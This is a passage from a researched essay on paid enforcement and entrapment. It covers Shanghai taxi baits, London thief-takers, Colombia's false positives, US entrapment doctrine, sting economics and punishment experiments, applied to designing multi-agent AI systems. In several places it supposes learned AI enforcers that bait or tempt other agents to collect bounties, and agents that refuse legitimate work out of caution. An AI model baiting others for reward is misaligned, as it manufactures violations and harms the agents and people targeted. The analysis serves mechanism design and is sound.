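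The same method would affect targets that are not already offenders differently. An agent that can't tell a real offer from bait might protect itself by turning down both. That caution prevents fraud when the agent is a scammer, but it would lead an honest agent in a marketplace full of paid enforcers to refuse legitimate work.

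## People who were paid for each offender caught

People have provoked violations for money, though no experiment has yet shown an artificial agent doing so for a bounty. In Shanghai in 2009, traffic officers used members of the public, known as baits, to flag down cars and beg for a lift. The officers then stopped the cars and fined the drivers for running illegal taxis.

The city had been cracking down on unlicensed taxis since about 2000. According to *Caught in a web of deceit* (Cao, 2009), officers caught about 50,000 drivers a year and could fine each one 2,000 to 50,000 yuan. The district of Minhang alone reported more than 5,000 cases and more than 50 million yuan in fines for 2007 and 2008 combined, an average of about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) per driver.

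### Two lifts in Shanghai

On 8 September 2009 Zhang Hui, a marketing manager, was driving to work in Minhang when a man who appeared to have a stomach ache begged for a ride. The man offered to pay 10 yuan, according to *Driver stuck with whopping fine for his kindness* (Zhang Kun, 2009). When they arrived, the passenger pulled the key out of the ignition. Men in uniform dragged Zhang out of the car, accused him of operating an illegal taxi and fined him 10,000 yuan.

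Five weeks later, in Shanghai's Pudong district, a man standing in the road waved down a company minivan driven by Sun Zhongjie, a 19-year-old who had moved to the city two days earlier. The man got in, said he was sick and cold, and begged for a lift. Within minutes a van cut in front of them. By Sun's account, the passenger put a foot on the brake, took the key, threw a 10-yuan note at him and jumped out. Officers confiscated the minivan and told Sun he faced a fine of 10,000 yuan. Sun cut off his little finger in protest, and the case became national news.

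Pudong's urban management department investigated and cleared the officers within a week. A second team of 12, including lawmakers, lawyers and media representatives, then examined the enforcement unit's records. SHINE's *'Black cab' squad used entrapment* reports that the team found the passenger, Chen Xiongjie, had acted as a witness for the unit before, and that an officer had told him when and where the crackdown would take place. On 26 October the head of Pudong district apologised and admitted that officers had paid Chen to act as bait.

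The Minhang team withdrew Zhang's fine the same day but conceded only that it had too little evidence. Zhang continued with a lawsuit and won on 19 November. *'Taxi' entrapment was illegal, court rules* (Cao, 2009) reports that this was the first time a Shanghai court had ruled that a traffic enforcement team acted illegally in the crackdown. Zhang said that many other drivers had sued over similar traps and all had lost.

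By then the city had changed its position. It prohibited improper ways of collecting evidence and put a deputy mayor in charge of a task force on enforcement. Yu Zhengsheng, the head of the Communist Party in Shanghai, called the entrapment of illegal taxi drivers "totally wrong". He blamed the city's rewards for tip-offs, which had created professional informants, and said that nobody had examined the policy's legal consequences before the city introduced it (Cao, 2009, *Taxi entrapment was 'totally wrong'*).

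### What the baits earned

Accounts of the baits' pay differ. Officially, districts paid between 200 and 600 yuan for a tip about an illegal taxi. Minhang's lawyer said that the man who stopped Zhang had acted alone to earn this reward and had no connection with the officers. Coonan's *Entrapment of illegal cabbies angers public* reports that a senior official in Pudong confirmed that Chen was on the enforcement team's payroll. The official did not say how much Chen earned or whether his pay depended on the number of drivers caught. A Shanghai lawyer told Cao that officers and baits often split the fine, and one man told state television that he made 20,000 yuan a month as a bait.

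The tip rewards can't easily explain an income of that size. At 600 yuan per driver, the man on television would have needed at least 33 catches a month to earn the 20,000 yuan he reported. The Beijing Morning Post reported that Shanghai had more than 1,000 baits. If 1,000 baits had shared all 50,000 cases a year equally, each would have helped to catch about four drivers a month and earned about 2,500 yuan in tip rewards. Half of the 10,000-yuan fines from four drivers would be 20,000 yuan, the same as the income he reported. The match may be a coincidence, since nobody knows how many cases involved a bait.

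Even the smallest reward made baiting worthwhile. A bait who gave up a 10-yuan note on every attempt would break even on 200-yuan rewards if one attempt in twenty led to a catch. The fines also gave the enforcement teams a reason to use baits, even if some baits earned only a fixed wage.

### Where entrapment became framing

To prove that a car was an illegal taxi, officers needed the passenger to say he had paid the driver. A traffic officer told Cao that real passengers often refused. A hired passenger would always say it, but then the evidence came from someone working for the enforcers.

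This check could not distinguish between very different kinds of driver, some of whom were already looking for fares. Coonan says private drivers in Chinese cities commonly pick up stranded people for about 10 yuan, and a bait who got into such a car did not cause an extra offence. In March 2008 an illegal taxi driver, angry at having been caught, stabbed a bait named Chen Sujun to death.

Other drivers had no intention of charging anyone. If one of them accepted 10 yuan from a passenger who seemed ill, the offence was real but the bait had caused it, so this was entrapment. Zhang may have been entrapped this way, though the reports show only that the man offered to pay, not that Zhang agreed. Sun said that he took no money. If that is true, he committed no offence by carrying the passenger for free, and the note thrown into the minivan was false evidence. In that case he was framed, although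 officials and newspapers called both cases entrapment.

All these drivers would look the same in an officer's file, with a passenger who said he had paid and perhaps a banknote in the car. Sun's case exposed the scheme because the same passenger repeatedly appeared as a witness. This was in the unit's own records all along, but the first investigators overlooked or ignored it.

Sun also had only two days to learn about baits. A newcomer who wants to help a sick stranger is easier to trap than an experienced illegal driver, who might recognise a bait, much as the targets in the earlier calculations learn to resist. Nobody reported that baits deliberately sought newcomers. A professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology warned that people would stop doing good deeds if giving a lift could cost them 10,000 yuan.

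### Thief-takers in London

In eighteenth-century London, the rewards for convicting robbers were large, and the penalty for the robber was death. England had no professional police, so private individuals called thief-takers tracked down criminals for money. The state paid £40 for each convicted highway robber, and a royal proclamation in 1720 offered another £100 for robbers convicted in and around London. One conviction could therefore bring in £140, while an artisan family spent about £40 a year, according to Clayton and Shoemaker.

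The larger reward lapsed three times and ended for good in June 1752. The state went on paying the £40 rewards. According to the payment records in Clayton and Shoemaker, it paid an average of about 117 a year in their two sample periods between 1727 and 1752, and about 300 a year between 1780 and 1784. These figures contradict Friedman's (1995) claim in *Making Sense of English Law Enforcement in the Eighteenth Century* that England largely abandoned rewards around 1752. By the time Parliament abolished the £40 rewards in 1818, critics had long complained that they encouraged perjury and made juries reluctant to convict.

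Jury trials were the check on these payments. Once a jury convicted somebody of the full offence, the state almost always paid. At the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, it paid £40 rewards for about 95% of defendants fully convicted of highway robbery, burglary or housebreaking. Judges divided the money among everyone who had helped, typically seven people, including the victim and the witnesses.

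A gang of thief-takers that included Stephen MacDaniel exploited this arrangement by supplying the victim. In July 1754 they induced Peter Kelly and John Ellis, "two young lads", to rob James Salmon, a gang member, on the highway at Deptford, according to a trial report that the blogger carolineld (2009) quotes. Salmon could then testify as the victim and claim a share of the reward. Two convictions at £40 each would have brought in £80. Friedman mentions an entrapment case in which the organisers stood to gain £120.

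Joseph Cox, a high constable, exposed the plot the following month at the Kent Assizes, the court where the gang was prosecuting Kelly and Ellis. Cox had captured the gang's agent, Blee, and hidden him so well that the others could not find him, according to the long title of Cox's own pamphlet, *A faithful narrative of the most wicked and inhuman transactions*. In February 1756 an Old Bailey jury convicted MacDaniel, Salmon and two others of conspiracy.

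The same gang also framed people. According to London Lives, a historical project on the city's poor, MacDaniel, John Berry and Mary Jones accused Joshua Kidden of robbing Jones. Kidden maintained his innocence until he was hanged in February 1754, and the prison chaplain believed him. In June 1756 a jury convicted all three accusers of murder. They were sentenced to death, but the authorities put them in the pillory instead. London Lives suggests that officials either doubted whether "murder by perjury" was a valid charge or feared what the thief-takers might reveal about them.

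Entrapment had an advantage over framing for the gang because it let the prosecution use true evidence. Kelly and Ellis had taken part in a robbery, whereas the case against Kidden depended entirely on lies. But entrapment required an agent to recruit the robbers, and the plot failed when Cox captured that agent.

Juries sometimes recognised false accusations. Between 1730 and 1732, John Waller repeatedly prosecuted innocent people for highway robbery. Several juries acquitted the defendants. He won few convictions, and judges doubted his evidence enough that only one of the people convicted was hanged. Waller worked alone and kept appearing in court as the victim. The MacDaniel gang could divide the roles of victim, witness and thief-taker among its members, and it seems to have brought most of its cases outside London, where a court was probably less likely to recognise the same people.

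### The thief-taker's supply of thieves

Other thief-takers lived off crimes they had not provoked. Jonathan Wild, the most famous of them, returned stolen property to its owners for a fee. He could often find it because his gang had stolen it. Between 1714 and 1724 he also helped prosecute as many as 150 thieves, including rivals and associates who had fallen out of favour. The threat of prosecution gave him power over other thieves.

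Jonathan Wild made money from thieves in two ways, which gave him a reason to withhold enforcement. A thief left free kept supplying goods for Wild to sell back to their owners, and Wild could still turn the thief in for a reward later. If rewards for convictions had been his only income, he would have had less reason to leave thieves alone. His business ended when he was executed in 1725.

The size of the reward also affected whom thief-takers pursued. In a trial in 1735, a witness said he had suggested arresting a man for housebreaking, and another thief-taker had replied that it was not worth his while for only £40. Convicting a street robber would have brought £140. The remark is second-hand, however, and somebody arrested the suspect anyway.

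The Old Bailey tried over two-thirds more people for highway robbery when the £100 reward was available than when it had lapsed. Clayton and Shoemaker think the reward led victims to prosecute robbers they would otherwise have let go. They admit there may also have been more robberies, since the government offered the money when it believed robbery was rising. Entrapment and framing would also have increased the number of trials, and the court statistics can't show how much each cause contributed.

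Paying by conviction also made trials less reliable. Witnesses earned nothing if the jury convicted the defendant of a lesser offence, so they had a reason to exaggerate. John Townshend, an experienced police officer, told a parliamentary committee in 1816 that officers could be "dangerous creatures" because profit might bias their evidence towards conviction. Friedman notes that jurors who knew about the rewards were less inclined to believe paid witnesses. This must have helped some guilty defendants as well as innocent ones.

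Friedman also suggests that even if a set-up creates a crime, it might reduce crime overall by making criminals afraid to trust their partners. That could deter people who were already looking for accomplices, but it would not justify recruiting somebody who was not planning a robbery. Nobody has measured whether London's robbers became more careful after the scandal.

### Ten shillings for a beggar

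The MacDaniel gang had to deceive the people it recruited, because nobody would agree to hang for a share of the reward. Where the punishment was mild, an enforcer could pay someone to break the law. Garoupa and Klerman call this collusion and predict that it happens when the reward is larger than the offender's loss from being punished.

Garoupa and Klerman give the example of a 1744 law that paid ten shillings to anyone who brought a beggar before a magistrate. The beggar spent a few days in a house of correction, which they think was no worse for a beggar than losing a few shillings. If it was as bad as losing three, an enforcer could give the beggar five of the ten shillings, leaving the beggar two shillings better off and the enforcer five. Garoupa and Klerman quote the historian Leon Radzinowicz, who found such deals "common everywhere" and wrote that enforcers often bribed people to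 commit an act of vagrancy.

A magistrate could verify that the person had begged without learning who had paid them to do it. Unlike the staged violation in the berry game, the scheme was profitable because the state paid the reward from its own funds while the offender lost little.

The City of London spent £35 on rewards for catching vagrants and on removing them in 1747, and £132 in 1751, according to London Lives. Some of that increase may have gone to people who staged their arrests. But real wages had also fallen, tens of thousands of soldiers and sailors were coming home from war, many to unemployment, and the City had begun to advertise the rewards. Each of these changes would have raised spending even without collusion.

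### Colombia's "false positives"

In an extreme case of framing, Colombian soldiers killed civilians and reported them as guerrillas. Colombians call these killings "false positives". They began before Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002 but increased sharply after his government strengthened the army's incentives to fight guerrillas. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights estimated that soldiers may have killed as many as 5,000 civilians this way (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020, *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*).

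Some of the incentives were informal, such as holidays, medals and better chances of promotion. One soldier said a killing earned his unit 15 days of leave. A secret army directive of November 2005 also set out cash rewards for killing or capturing members of illegal groups. The rewards were meant for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some soldiers received them. It limited the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders, but not for ordinary fighters. Soldiers did not need a superior officer's approval before an operation, and they could justify a killing with intelligence they produced afterwards.

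Soldiers abducted people or lured them to remote places, killed them and planted weapons on the bodies. Local prosecutors were supposed to investigate combat deaths and pass suspicious cases to judges, but many were ineffective or corrupt, and some officers tried to obstruct them. The staging was sometimes crude. One dead man was wearing his boots on the wrong feet, and forensic tests showed that a weapon placed in a victim's hands had never been fired. Often only other soldiers could contradict the killers' account, whereas a driver in Shanghai could at least dispute the charge.

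The killings fell after 2008, when the press reported that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town next to Bogotá. The government changed the directive, dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors. By early 2014, 4,262 members of the armed forces were under investigation.

Acemoglu and colleagues compared municipalities between 2000 and 2010 to test whether incentives could explain the pattern. The army had grown so fast that colonels commanded some brigades normally led by generals. Promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, so colonels had more to gain from a high body count than generals did. While the incentives were in force, false positives rose more where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades and where local courts were weaker. The trends had been similar before 2003, and the differences disappeared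 after 2008.

Accidental civilian deaths from heavier fighting don't seem to explain the false positives. Killings of real guerrillas declined during this period while false positives rose, partly because the guerrillas had withdrawn to more remote areas. Security also didn't improve noticeably more in places with many colonels. Acemoglu and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove causation, since something else may have changed in the same places at the same time.

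One brigade's record closely fits their explanation. A colonel who confessed to 57 false positives said the brigade's commander, also a colonel, set targets for killings and wanted to lead the national ranking. When a general took over and investigated, the brigade's reported killings fell from 181 to 60 a year.

The study also includes a simple model of what an imperfect check does to the incentive. In the model, the army rewards a measured performance of

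$$\hat{q}_T = q_T + \alpha q_F,$$

where $q_T$ stands for real guerrillas killed, $q_F$ for civilians whom soldiers pass off as guerrillas, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, for how easily they can do so. Better courts lower $\alpha$. If investigators detected every false report, $\alpha$ would be zero and killing civilians would earn nothing. A provoked violation would still earn full credit, because it is real.

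### Why scandals don't give a rate

These schemes came to light only through unusual events. Earlier drivers had taken Shanghai's enforcement teams to court without success, and officials took Sun's complaint seriously only after his injury made it a national story. Cox had to capture and hide a member of the gang. Less dramatic cases probably left no trace, so the number of known cases is weak evidence of how often enforcers provoked or invented offences.

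The available estimates of how many innocent drivers were caught are weak. Hao Jinsong, the lawyer who represented Sun and Zhang, said that Shanghai's stings caught several thousand a year, but he was an advocate for the drivers and did not explain where the figure came from. If the number were three thousand, it would be 6% of the 50,000 annual cases.

Clayton and Shoemaker identified 485 people who received rewards in London between 1728 and 1733. Over 90% collected money at only one of the court sessions with surviving records, which suggests that most were victims or passers-by rather than professional thief-takers. Apart from the scandals involving Wild and MacDaniel, Clayton and Shoemaker found little evidence of widespread corruption. The historian Ruth Paley, however, believes that corruption was endemic among thief-takers in the mid-eighteenth century. Trial records can't settle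 the disagreement, because a successful set-up appears in them as an ordinary conviction. Clayton and Shoemaker consider it impossible to estimate how many thief-takers were corrupt.

None of the cases provides a counterfactual violation rate either. Working out how many offences Shanghai's baits caused would require knowing how many of the same drivers would have carried a paying passenger that day anyway. The 50,000 annual cases include both drivers who were already working illegally and drivers whom baits had tempted or framed.

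The known cases probably also overrepresent framing. An innocent person has good reason to protest, and friends or relatives may continue after the person's death, as Kidden's friends could have done. Someone who gave in to temptation did break the rule and may be too ashamed to complain, or may never learn that the other party was working for the enforcer. A beggar who had taken half of a ten-shilling reward had no reason to tell anyone.

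## How courts and economists separate a fair sting from a manufactured offence

Police officers who pose as drug buyers also create offences, and courts usually convict the people they catch. But a Shanghai court ruled against the traffic team that fined Zhang Hui after a decoy got into his car. American judges have tried to explain the difference since the early twentieth century, and economists have since tried too. A designer can use their answers to judge an agent that learns to lay bait.

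### What a sting is for

*Sting Operations, Undercover Agents, and Entrapment* (Hay, 2005) defines a sting as any effort by the authorities to encourage an offence so that they can punish it. A sting can reveal who is already willing to offend and deter people by mixing fake criminal opportunities with real ones.

Police in western Massachusetts had heard that a man named Charles Nunez sold explosives to gangs. In 1995 an informant asked him for pipe bombs. Nunez readily agreed, boasted of earlier deals and made nine bombs. He was paid $75 and later sentenced to ten years in prison. The police had staged the sale, but few people could have filled the order, so his response was strong evidence that he sold explosives at other times too.

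Hay uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to express how much a sting reveals:

$$\text{odds that the target is an offender} = \text{background odds} \times \frac{P(\text{takes bait} \mid \text{offender})}{P(\text{takes bait} \mid \text{non-offender})}.$$

An offender here is someone who would have committed the same kind of offence without the police. Suppose offenders are five times as likely as other people to take a certain bait. If the police offer it to suspects who are twice as likely to be offenders as not, the odds that a person they catch is an offender are 10 to 1. If they offer it to a crowd with one offender for every 20 other people, the odds are 1 to 4, so four out of five people they catch would be non-offenders.

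What a sting reveals about its target also depends on the bait. Someone who pulls packaged cocaine out of a pocket on request is almost certainly a dealer, whereas an honest person might take a large sum of cash that seemed to carry no risk. Some bait reveals almost nothing, such as the pleas of informants Hay describes, who earn money or leniency for each arrest and beg their friends for drugs, claiming to be desperately ill or in debt to dangerous people. Hay says courts generally throw out convictions that result from paying informants per arrest, citing one case from Florida and one from New Jersey.

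Stings can also deter buyers. If buyers can't tell officers from dealers, every offer becomes riskier, including the real ones. Hay compares this to the used-car market, where "lemons" (bad cars) make buyers wary of good ones. Suppose a buyer would gain $1,000 from a real deal and lose $10,000 in a sting. If more than one offer in eleven comes from an officer, the buyer does better to refuse them all.

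These two purposes often conflict. The police keep a sting secret if they want to identify offenders, but announce it if they want to deter them. A deterrent sting must also imitate whatever real criminals do. Some police departments used to forbid officers to propose a deal, so experienced criminals waited for the other side to propose one, knowing that anyone who did was not an officer. So if real criminals use threats or very large offers, officers must sometimes use them too, and will then catch some people whom no real criminal would have approached.

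AI makes imitation easier. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an investigator in Livonia, Michigan, used an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy on a dating app, and police arrested a man who came to meet the boy. A company now offers AI personas to police departments across the United States, according to KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026).

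A sting can be meant to deter offences or to catch offenders, and a bounty for each catch serves neither purpose well. A sting that deterred everyone would catch nobody, so the enforcer would earn nothing. The enforcer also has no reason to prefer bait that only offenders would take, since bait that tempts everyone brings in more bounties.

### Two tests from one sale of whisky

Both American tests for entrapment go back to *Sorrells v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1932, during Prohibition. An undercover agent asked Sorrells, a factory worker in North Carolina, for liquor. Sorrells said he had none, and a second request also failed. The two men had served in the same army division in the First World War, and after some talk about the war the agent asked again. Sorrells went out, came back with half a gallon of whisky and sold it to him for $5. Sorrells received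 an 18-month prison sentence.

The trial judge had not let the jury consider entrapment. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, but the justices disagreed about why. Chief Justice Hughes, writing for the majority, argued that Congress could not have meant the law to punish otherwise innocent people whom officials had lured into breaking it. The defendant's character therefore mattered, and the prosecution could try to show that he was already inclined to sell liquor. This became the subjective test, under which a court asks whether the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime.

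Justice Roberts considered the defendant's character irrelevant. He argued that courts should refuse to try any crime that government agents had instigated, and that a bad reputation could not justify creating a new crime to punish someone for old ones. His view became the objective test, under which a court asks whether the officers' methods went too far. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential set of model laws, methods go too far if they create a substantial risk of drawing in people who were not ready to commit the offence. Hay reports that the subjective test predominates in the United States, though most jurisdictions combine the two in some way.

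Hughes also cited the case of the MacDaniel gang, whose member Salmon had arranged for two young men to rob him. The case illustrates a separate rule that if the supposed victim of a theft has agreed to it, an element of the crime is missing and the accused needs no entrapment defence. That rule could not help Sorrells, because selling whisky was illegal even when the buyer agreed.

### Twenty-six months of letters

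The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) depended on when a court should measure a defendant's predisposition. In 1984 Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines with photographs of naked boys, which was legal at the time. Congress soon made it a crime to receive sexually explicit pictures of children by mail, and postal inspectors found Jacobson's name on the mailing list of the bookshop that had sold him the magazines.

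From January 1985, two government agencies wrote to Jacobson under the names of five invented organisations and a pen pal. They sent questionnaires about his sexual interests and letters attacking censorship. The pen pal used mirroring, claiming to share whatever interests he expressed. After 26 months the agencies offered him illegal material for the first time. He ordered it both times they offered it, and inspectors arrested him after delivering the second order. In his house they found the two old magazines and what the government had sent him, but no other material of this kind.

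The government did not deny inducing the crime, so the case depended on predisposition. The justices decided, five to four, that the government had failed to prove it. The majority accepted that Jacobson was ready to break the law by May 1987, but the agencies had been working on him for more than two years by then and might have caused his readiness. The prosecution had to prove that he was predisposed before the agencies first contacted him. His legal purchase in 1984 was not enough to prove this, because most people obey a law even when they disapprove of it.

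Justice O'Connor, dissenting, would have measured predisposition later, when the government first suggested a crime. On this view, the government used the questionnaires only to find out whether Jacobson was interested, and he then accepted both offers without coaxing. O'Connor warned that under the majority's rule, every defendant would claim that some earlier contact had created the wish to offend.

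A court using the objective test would have asked whether the campaign was likely to draw in people who were not ready to offend. The justices' descriptions of the letters suggest opposite answers. The majority thought the letters put substantial pressure on Jacobson to buy the material as part of a fight against censorship, while O'Connor thought he could easily have thrown them away.

### A market price for temptation

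*Clarifying Entrapment* (Allen, Luttrell and Kreeger, 1999) argues that the subjective and objective tests will almost never lead to different verdicts. A jury can't observe predisposition directly, so under the subjective test it has to judge the defendant's response by imagining how a reasonable person would have reacted to the same offer. This is usually the same as deciding whether the offer would have tempted a reasonable person, which is what the objective test requires.

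They also argue that predisposition doesn't exist, because almost everyone would commit a crime for a high enough price. On this view, accepting an officer's offer shows only that the offer was high enough. This goes too far, because people's prices differ. A person who would sell drugs for $50 is much more likely to become a dealer than one who would do it only for $1 million.

The alternative proposed by Allen and colleagues, the market test, relies on this difference. It gives a defendant a strong claim to acquittal if the inducement, whether money or emotional pressure, was greater than real criminals offer. Someone who accepts the going rate would probably accept it from a real criminal too, but accepting a price that no criminal would pay reveals little about how a person normally behaves. Allen and colleagues conclude that the government entrapped Jacobson, because no real seller would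 court a customer for years before offering anything for sale. They find Sorrells's case harder to decide, since a real buyer might also have appealed to an old comrade.

The market test also protects people whom criminals would have had no reason to approach. In *United States v. Hollingsworth* (1994), an orthodontist and a businessman had two foreign banking licences but had never attracted a customer. When they advertised one of the licences for sale, the only reply came from a customs agent, who later drew them into laundering money. The appeals court found entrapment because the two men could not have become money launderers without the government's help.

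Hay objects that the market test makes sense only for stings meant to identify offenders. For deterrence, it may help if people know that an unusually attractive offer could also be a trap. Allen and colleagues expect such offers to weaken deterrence, because criminals would learn to recognise them as coming from the police and trust ordinary offers more. Neither article includes data to settle this.

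Allen and colleagues would also allow the defence when a private person does the entrapping, since an excessive offer is equally uninformative whoever makes it. Under the conventional legal view, the defence covers only entrapment by the government. Hay adds that it does not seem to apply to civil penalties or to the rules of private organisations. If a bounty-seeking agent baited another agent on a private platform and the platform fined the target, the target's owner probably could not rely on the defence unless the platform's own rules included it.

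### Why a defence can support the use of stings

Miceli's drug-market model explains how stings deter buyers. A person looks for drugs only if the gain from a purchase is at least

$$\hat{g} = \left(p + \frac{y}{x}\right)s,$$

where $s$ is the fine, $p$ is the chance that the police later catch someone who bought from a real dealer, and $y/x$ is the number of stings per real dealer. Suppose the fine is $1,000 and $p$ is 0.1. Without stings, anyone who would gain more than $100 goes looking. With five stings and four real dealers, as in the earlier example, the threshold rises to $1,350.

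Stings can be useful even when they deter nobody. When a buyer approaches an officer instead of a real dealer, the sting prevents the harm of that sale and saves the cost of catching the buyer later. Miceli calls this the diversion effect. The authorities should add stings until the cost of one more outweighs its benefits from deterrence and diversion.

So far, people who don't look for drugs are safe. Miceli then supposes that stings catch some of them too, at a fraction $\theta$ of the rate for people who are looking. The threshold becomes

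$$\hat{g}(\theta) = \left(p + \frac{y}{x}(1-\theta)\right)s.$$

At $\theta = 0.4$, it falls from $1,350 to $850. Obeying the law then protects people less, so breaking it becomes relatively more attractive. Wrongful punishment is also a harm in itself. Miceli expects that, on balance, authorities should use fewer stings when the stings might catch innocent people.

An entrapment defence that frees such people lowers $\theta$. If $\theta$ falls to 0.1, the threshold rises again to $1,225. The defence therefore supports the use of stings, because each one deters more offenders and harms fewer innocent people. This depends on whether courts can tell the two groups apart, since a defence that also freed real buyers would weaken deterrence.

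Hay applies a similar trade-off to the standard of proof. Suppose that convicting a non-offender does five times as much harm as the offence, and that the sting deters four offences for each non-offender it catches. A court should then convict if the odds that the defendant is an offender are better than 1 to 1 ($5 - 4 = 1$). If the sting deters nobody, the odds must be better than 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. Convictions based on bait that targets neither know about nor learn from would have to meet this stricter standard.

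### Applying the tests to learning agents

A designer can treat an artificial target's violation rate near a passive enforcer as its predisposition. This greatly weakens Allen and colleagues' argument that the two tests coincide, because that argument assumes nobody can observe predisposition.

Suppose the same bait raises one target's chance of a violation from 0.05 to 0.35 and another's from 0.40 to 0.70. In both cases it causes 30 extra violations per 100 encounters. The subjective test would protect the first target but perhaps not the second, which often breaks the rule anyway. An enforcer could then bait the second target freely and collect bounties on all the violations it caught, including those the bait caused. Roberts's objection applies here too, since a target's record does not justify causing new violations. The objective test would protect both targets equally because the bait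 is the same.

A target's behaviour without bait, however, depends on how often it finds an opportunity as well as on its predisposition, or willingness to take one. In Miceli's example, even the buyers who would have found no dealer without the stings were looking for drugs. To measure predisposition alone, the designer would have to give every target the same ordinary opportunity with no active enforcer present.

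To apply the objective test, the designer needs a record of the temptations that targets normally meet. In the berry game, the designer could record the share of berries within a target's reach that are taboo. Bait would be excessive if it was stronger than almost any temptation in the record. The record should come from a population without bounties, because enforcers who earn bounties might bait routinely and make strong bait look normal.

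A limit on the strength of bait doesn't limit how often an enforcer uses it. Suppose that, without interference, a target enters a patch where one berry in three is taboo in only one of every 100 encounters. If its chance of a violation is 0.35 there and 0.05 elsewhere, it breaks the rule about five times in 100 encounters. An enforcer that created such a patch every time would raise this to 35 without using unusually strong bait. Allen and colleagues treat repeated requests as part of the inducement, and a test for learned enforcers would also have to count how often they lay bait.

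Both tests become harder to apply when the target is still learning. Suppose an enforcer has already taught the target to break the rule and then offers it ordinary bait. If the designer copies the target just before that offer, which corresponds to the moment O'Connor chose, and tests the copy with a passive enforcer, the copy would still break the rule readily. The designer would wrongly conclude that the original enforcer had not caused the behaviour.

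The majority's rule in *Jacobson* corresponds to using a copy of the target from before the enforcer first contacted it. But that copy would also lack everything else the target had learned since then, some of which might have led it to break the rule anyway. The designer would therefore have to continue training the copy without the enforcer's influence, as in the earlier test for influence on learning. If the target is a language model whose network stays fixed, deleting the enforcer's messages from the text it reads and running it again may be enough.

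No court could rerun Jacobson's life without the letters, so the outcome depended on the burden of proof, which fell on the government. A designer must also decide who bears that burden in an open marketplace, where many targets belong to other companies and may be impossible to copy and rerun without the sting.

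## How people behave when punishers profit

A bounty can raise violations even when the enforcer has done nothing to bring them about, because some people behave more selfishly once they know that whoever punishes them will profit from it. Courts and designers who suspect entrapment, however, look for something the enforcer did to cause the violation.

*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports eight experiments with about 5,100 people in the United States, and a pooled analysis of the first four. In the basic game, the target receives $20 and either keeps it all or gives half to a second player, the receiver. An enforcer then decides whether to take a fixed sum from the target. Nobody receives the money taken. The instructions did not say that keeping the $20 was wrong, so a violation here means breaking an ordinary expectation of fairness.

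### Less sharing before any punishment

In the first experiment, 950 targets each played once. Some had no enforcer, some had an unpaid one, and the rest knew that their enforcer would receive a bonus for punishing, but not how much. Judging by the receivers' average earnings, about 58% of targets shared when there was no enforcer, 59% with an unpaid enforcer and 49% with a paid one. Whether the enforcer could take $5 or $10 made no clear difference. Targets chose before anyone could punish them, so the drop in sharing with paid enforcers can't have been a reaction to unfair treatment.

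In the second experiment, 334 targets played four rounds without an enforcer, then four with paid enforcers and four with unpaid ones, in either order. Paid enforcers earned 5 cents each time they punished, whatever the target had done. Sharing held steady with unpaid enforcers, but with paid ones it fell in the first round, before they had punished anybody, and stayed lower.

Payment also made enforcers punish more often, whether or not the target had shared. Paid enforcers punished 72% of targets who kept the money and 23% of those who shared, compared with 51% and 8% for unpaid enforcers. Targets had a slightly stronger reason to share when the enforcer was paid, because keeping the money then raised their chance of punishment by 49 percentage points rather than 43. Targets who cared only about money and knew these rates would not have shared less when enforcers were paid.

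In the pooled analysis, the odds that a given person shared were about a fifth as high with a paid enforcer as with an unpaid one. Someone who shared half the time with an unpaid enforcer would share about one time in six with a paid one. The average sharing rate falls by less, probably because many people always share or always keep the money.

### When enforcers punish only selfish targets

Alam and Rai next tested whether good experiences with paid enforcers would restore sharing. They led 994 targets to believe they were playing with a person, but a program took $10 from everyone who kept the money and nothing from anyone who shared. Over eight rounds, sharing rose at about the same rate whether or not the supposed enforcer was paid, so the gap between the two groups never closed. Because of the punishment, targets ended each round with $10 whether they kept the money or shared it, so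 they had no financial reason to do either.

A rule announced in advance worked better than experience. In the fourth experiment, some of the 1,011 targets knew that the enforcer could punish only those who kept everything. Paying the enforcer made almost no difference to whether these targets shared. Among the others, the odds of sharing were about twice as high with an unpaid enforcer as with a paid one.

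This last version comes closest to a bounty with verification, and it suggests that a bounty need not cause distrust if targets know that complying keeps them safe. But the enforcers in this game could not bait anyone. If enforcers can, a target may distrust even a verified bounty, because a target that complies now can still be tempted into a violation later.

### Why payment might have this effect

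Alam and Rai offer two explanations. Targets may expect a paid enforcer to punish them even if they share, which makes sharing seem pointless. They may also stop reading punishment as a sign that selfishness is wrong, and conclude that everyone in the game is out for money.

The direct evidence is stronger for the second explanation. When 403 people imagined playing the game, 72% of those who pictured a paid enforcer thought its purpose was to maximise earnings, compared with 53% of those who pictured an unpaid one. Average trust in the enforcer was only slightly lower in the paid group (3.20 versus 3.42), a difference that could be due to chance. The fourth experiment can't show which explanation is right, because telling targets that only selfish players could be punished both protected the others and implied that selfishness was wrong. Alam and Rai acknowledge that they have not separated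 the two explanations.

People who would benefit from more sharing do not foresee the problem with paying enforcers. Of 399 receivers offered a choice of enforcer, 42.5% chose a paid one, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Those who chose a paid enforcer who could take $10 could expect to earn $4.73, compared with $5.84 with no enforcer. A designer who adds a bounty to reduce violations may be relying on the same mistaken intuition.

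### What a punishment reveals

*Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience* (Xiao, 2013) tested whether profit weakens what punishment communicates, using a sender-receiver game in which one player sends another a message that may be true or false. When people knew that enforcers could make money by punishing, they no longer took punishment as a sign that someone had broken a norm, and it had much less influence on their behaviour.

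This is a reasonable response if paid enforcers punish more indiscriminately. In Alam and Rai's second experiment, unpaid enforcers were 6.4 times as likely to punish a target who kept the money as one who shared. Paid enforcers were 3.1 times as likely, so their punishment was weaker evidence of selfishness.

In a related game in *Justification and Legitimate Punishment* (Xiao and Tan, 2013), most enforcers who could profit from punishing did so whether or not the sender had lied. When enforcers had to explain their decisions, most punished only liars. Senders also seemed more likely to be honest when they knew the enforcer had to explain the decision.

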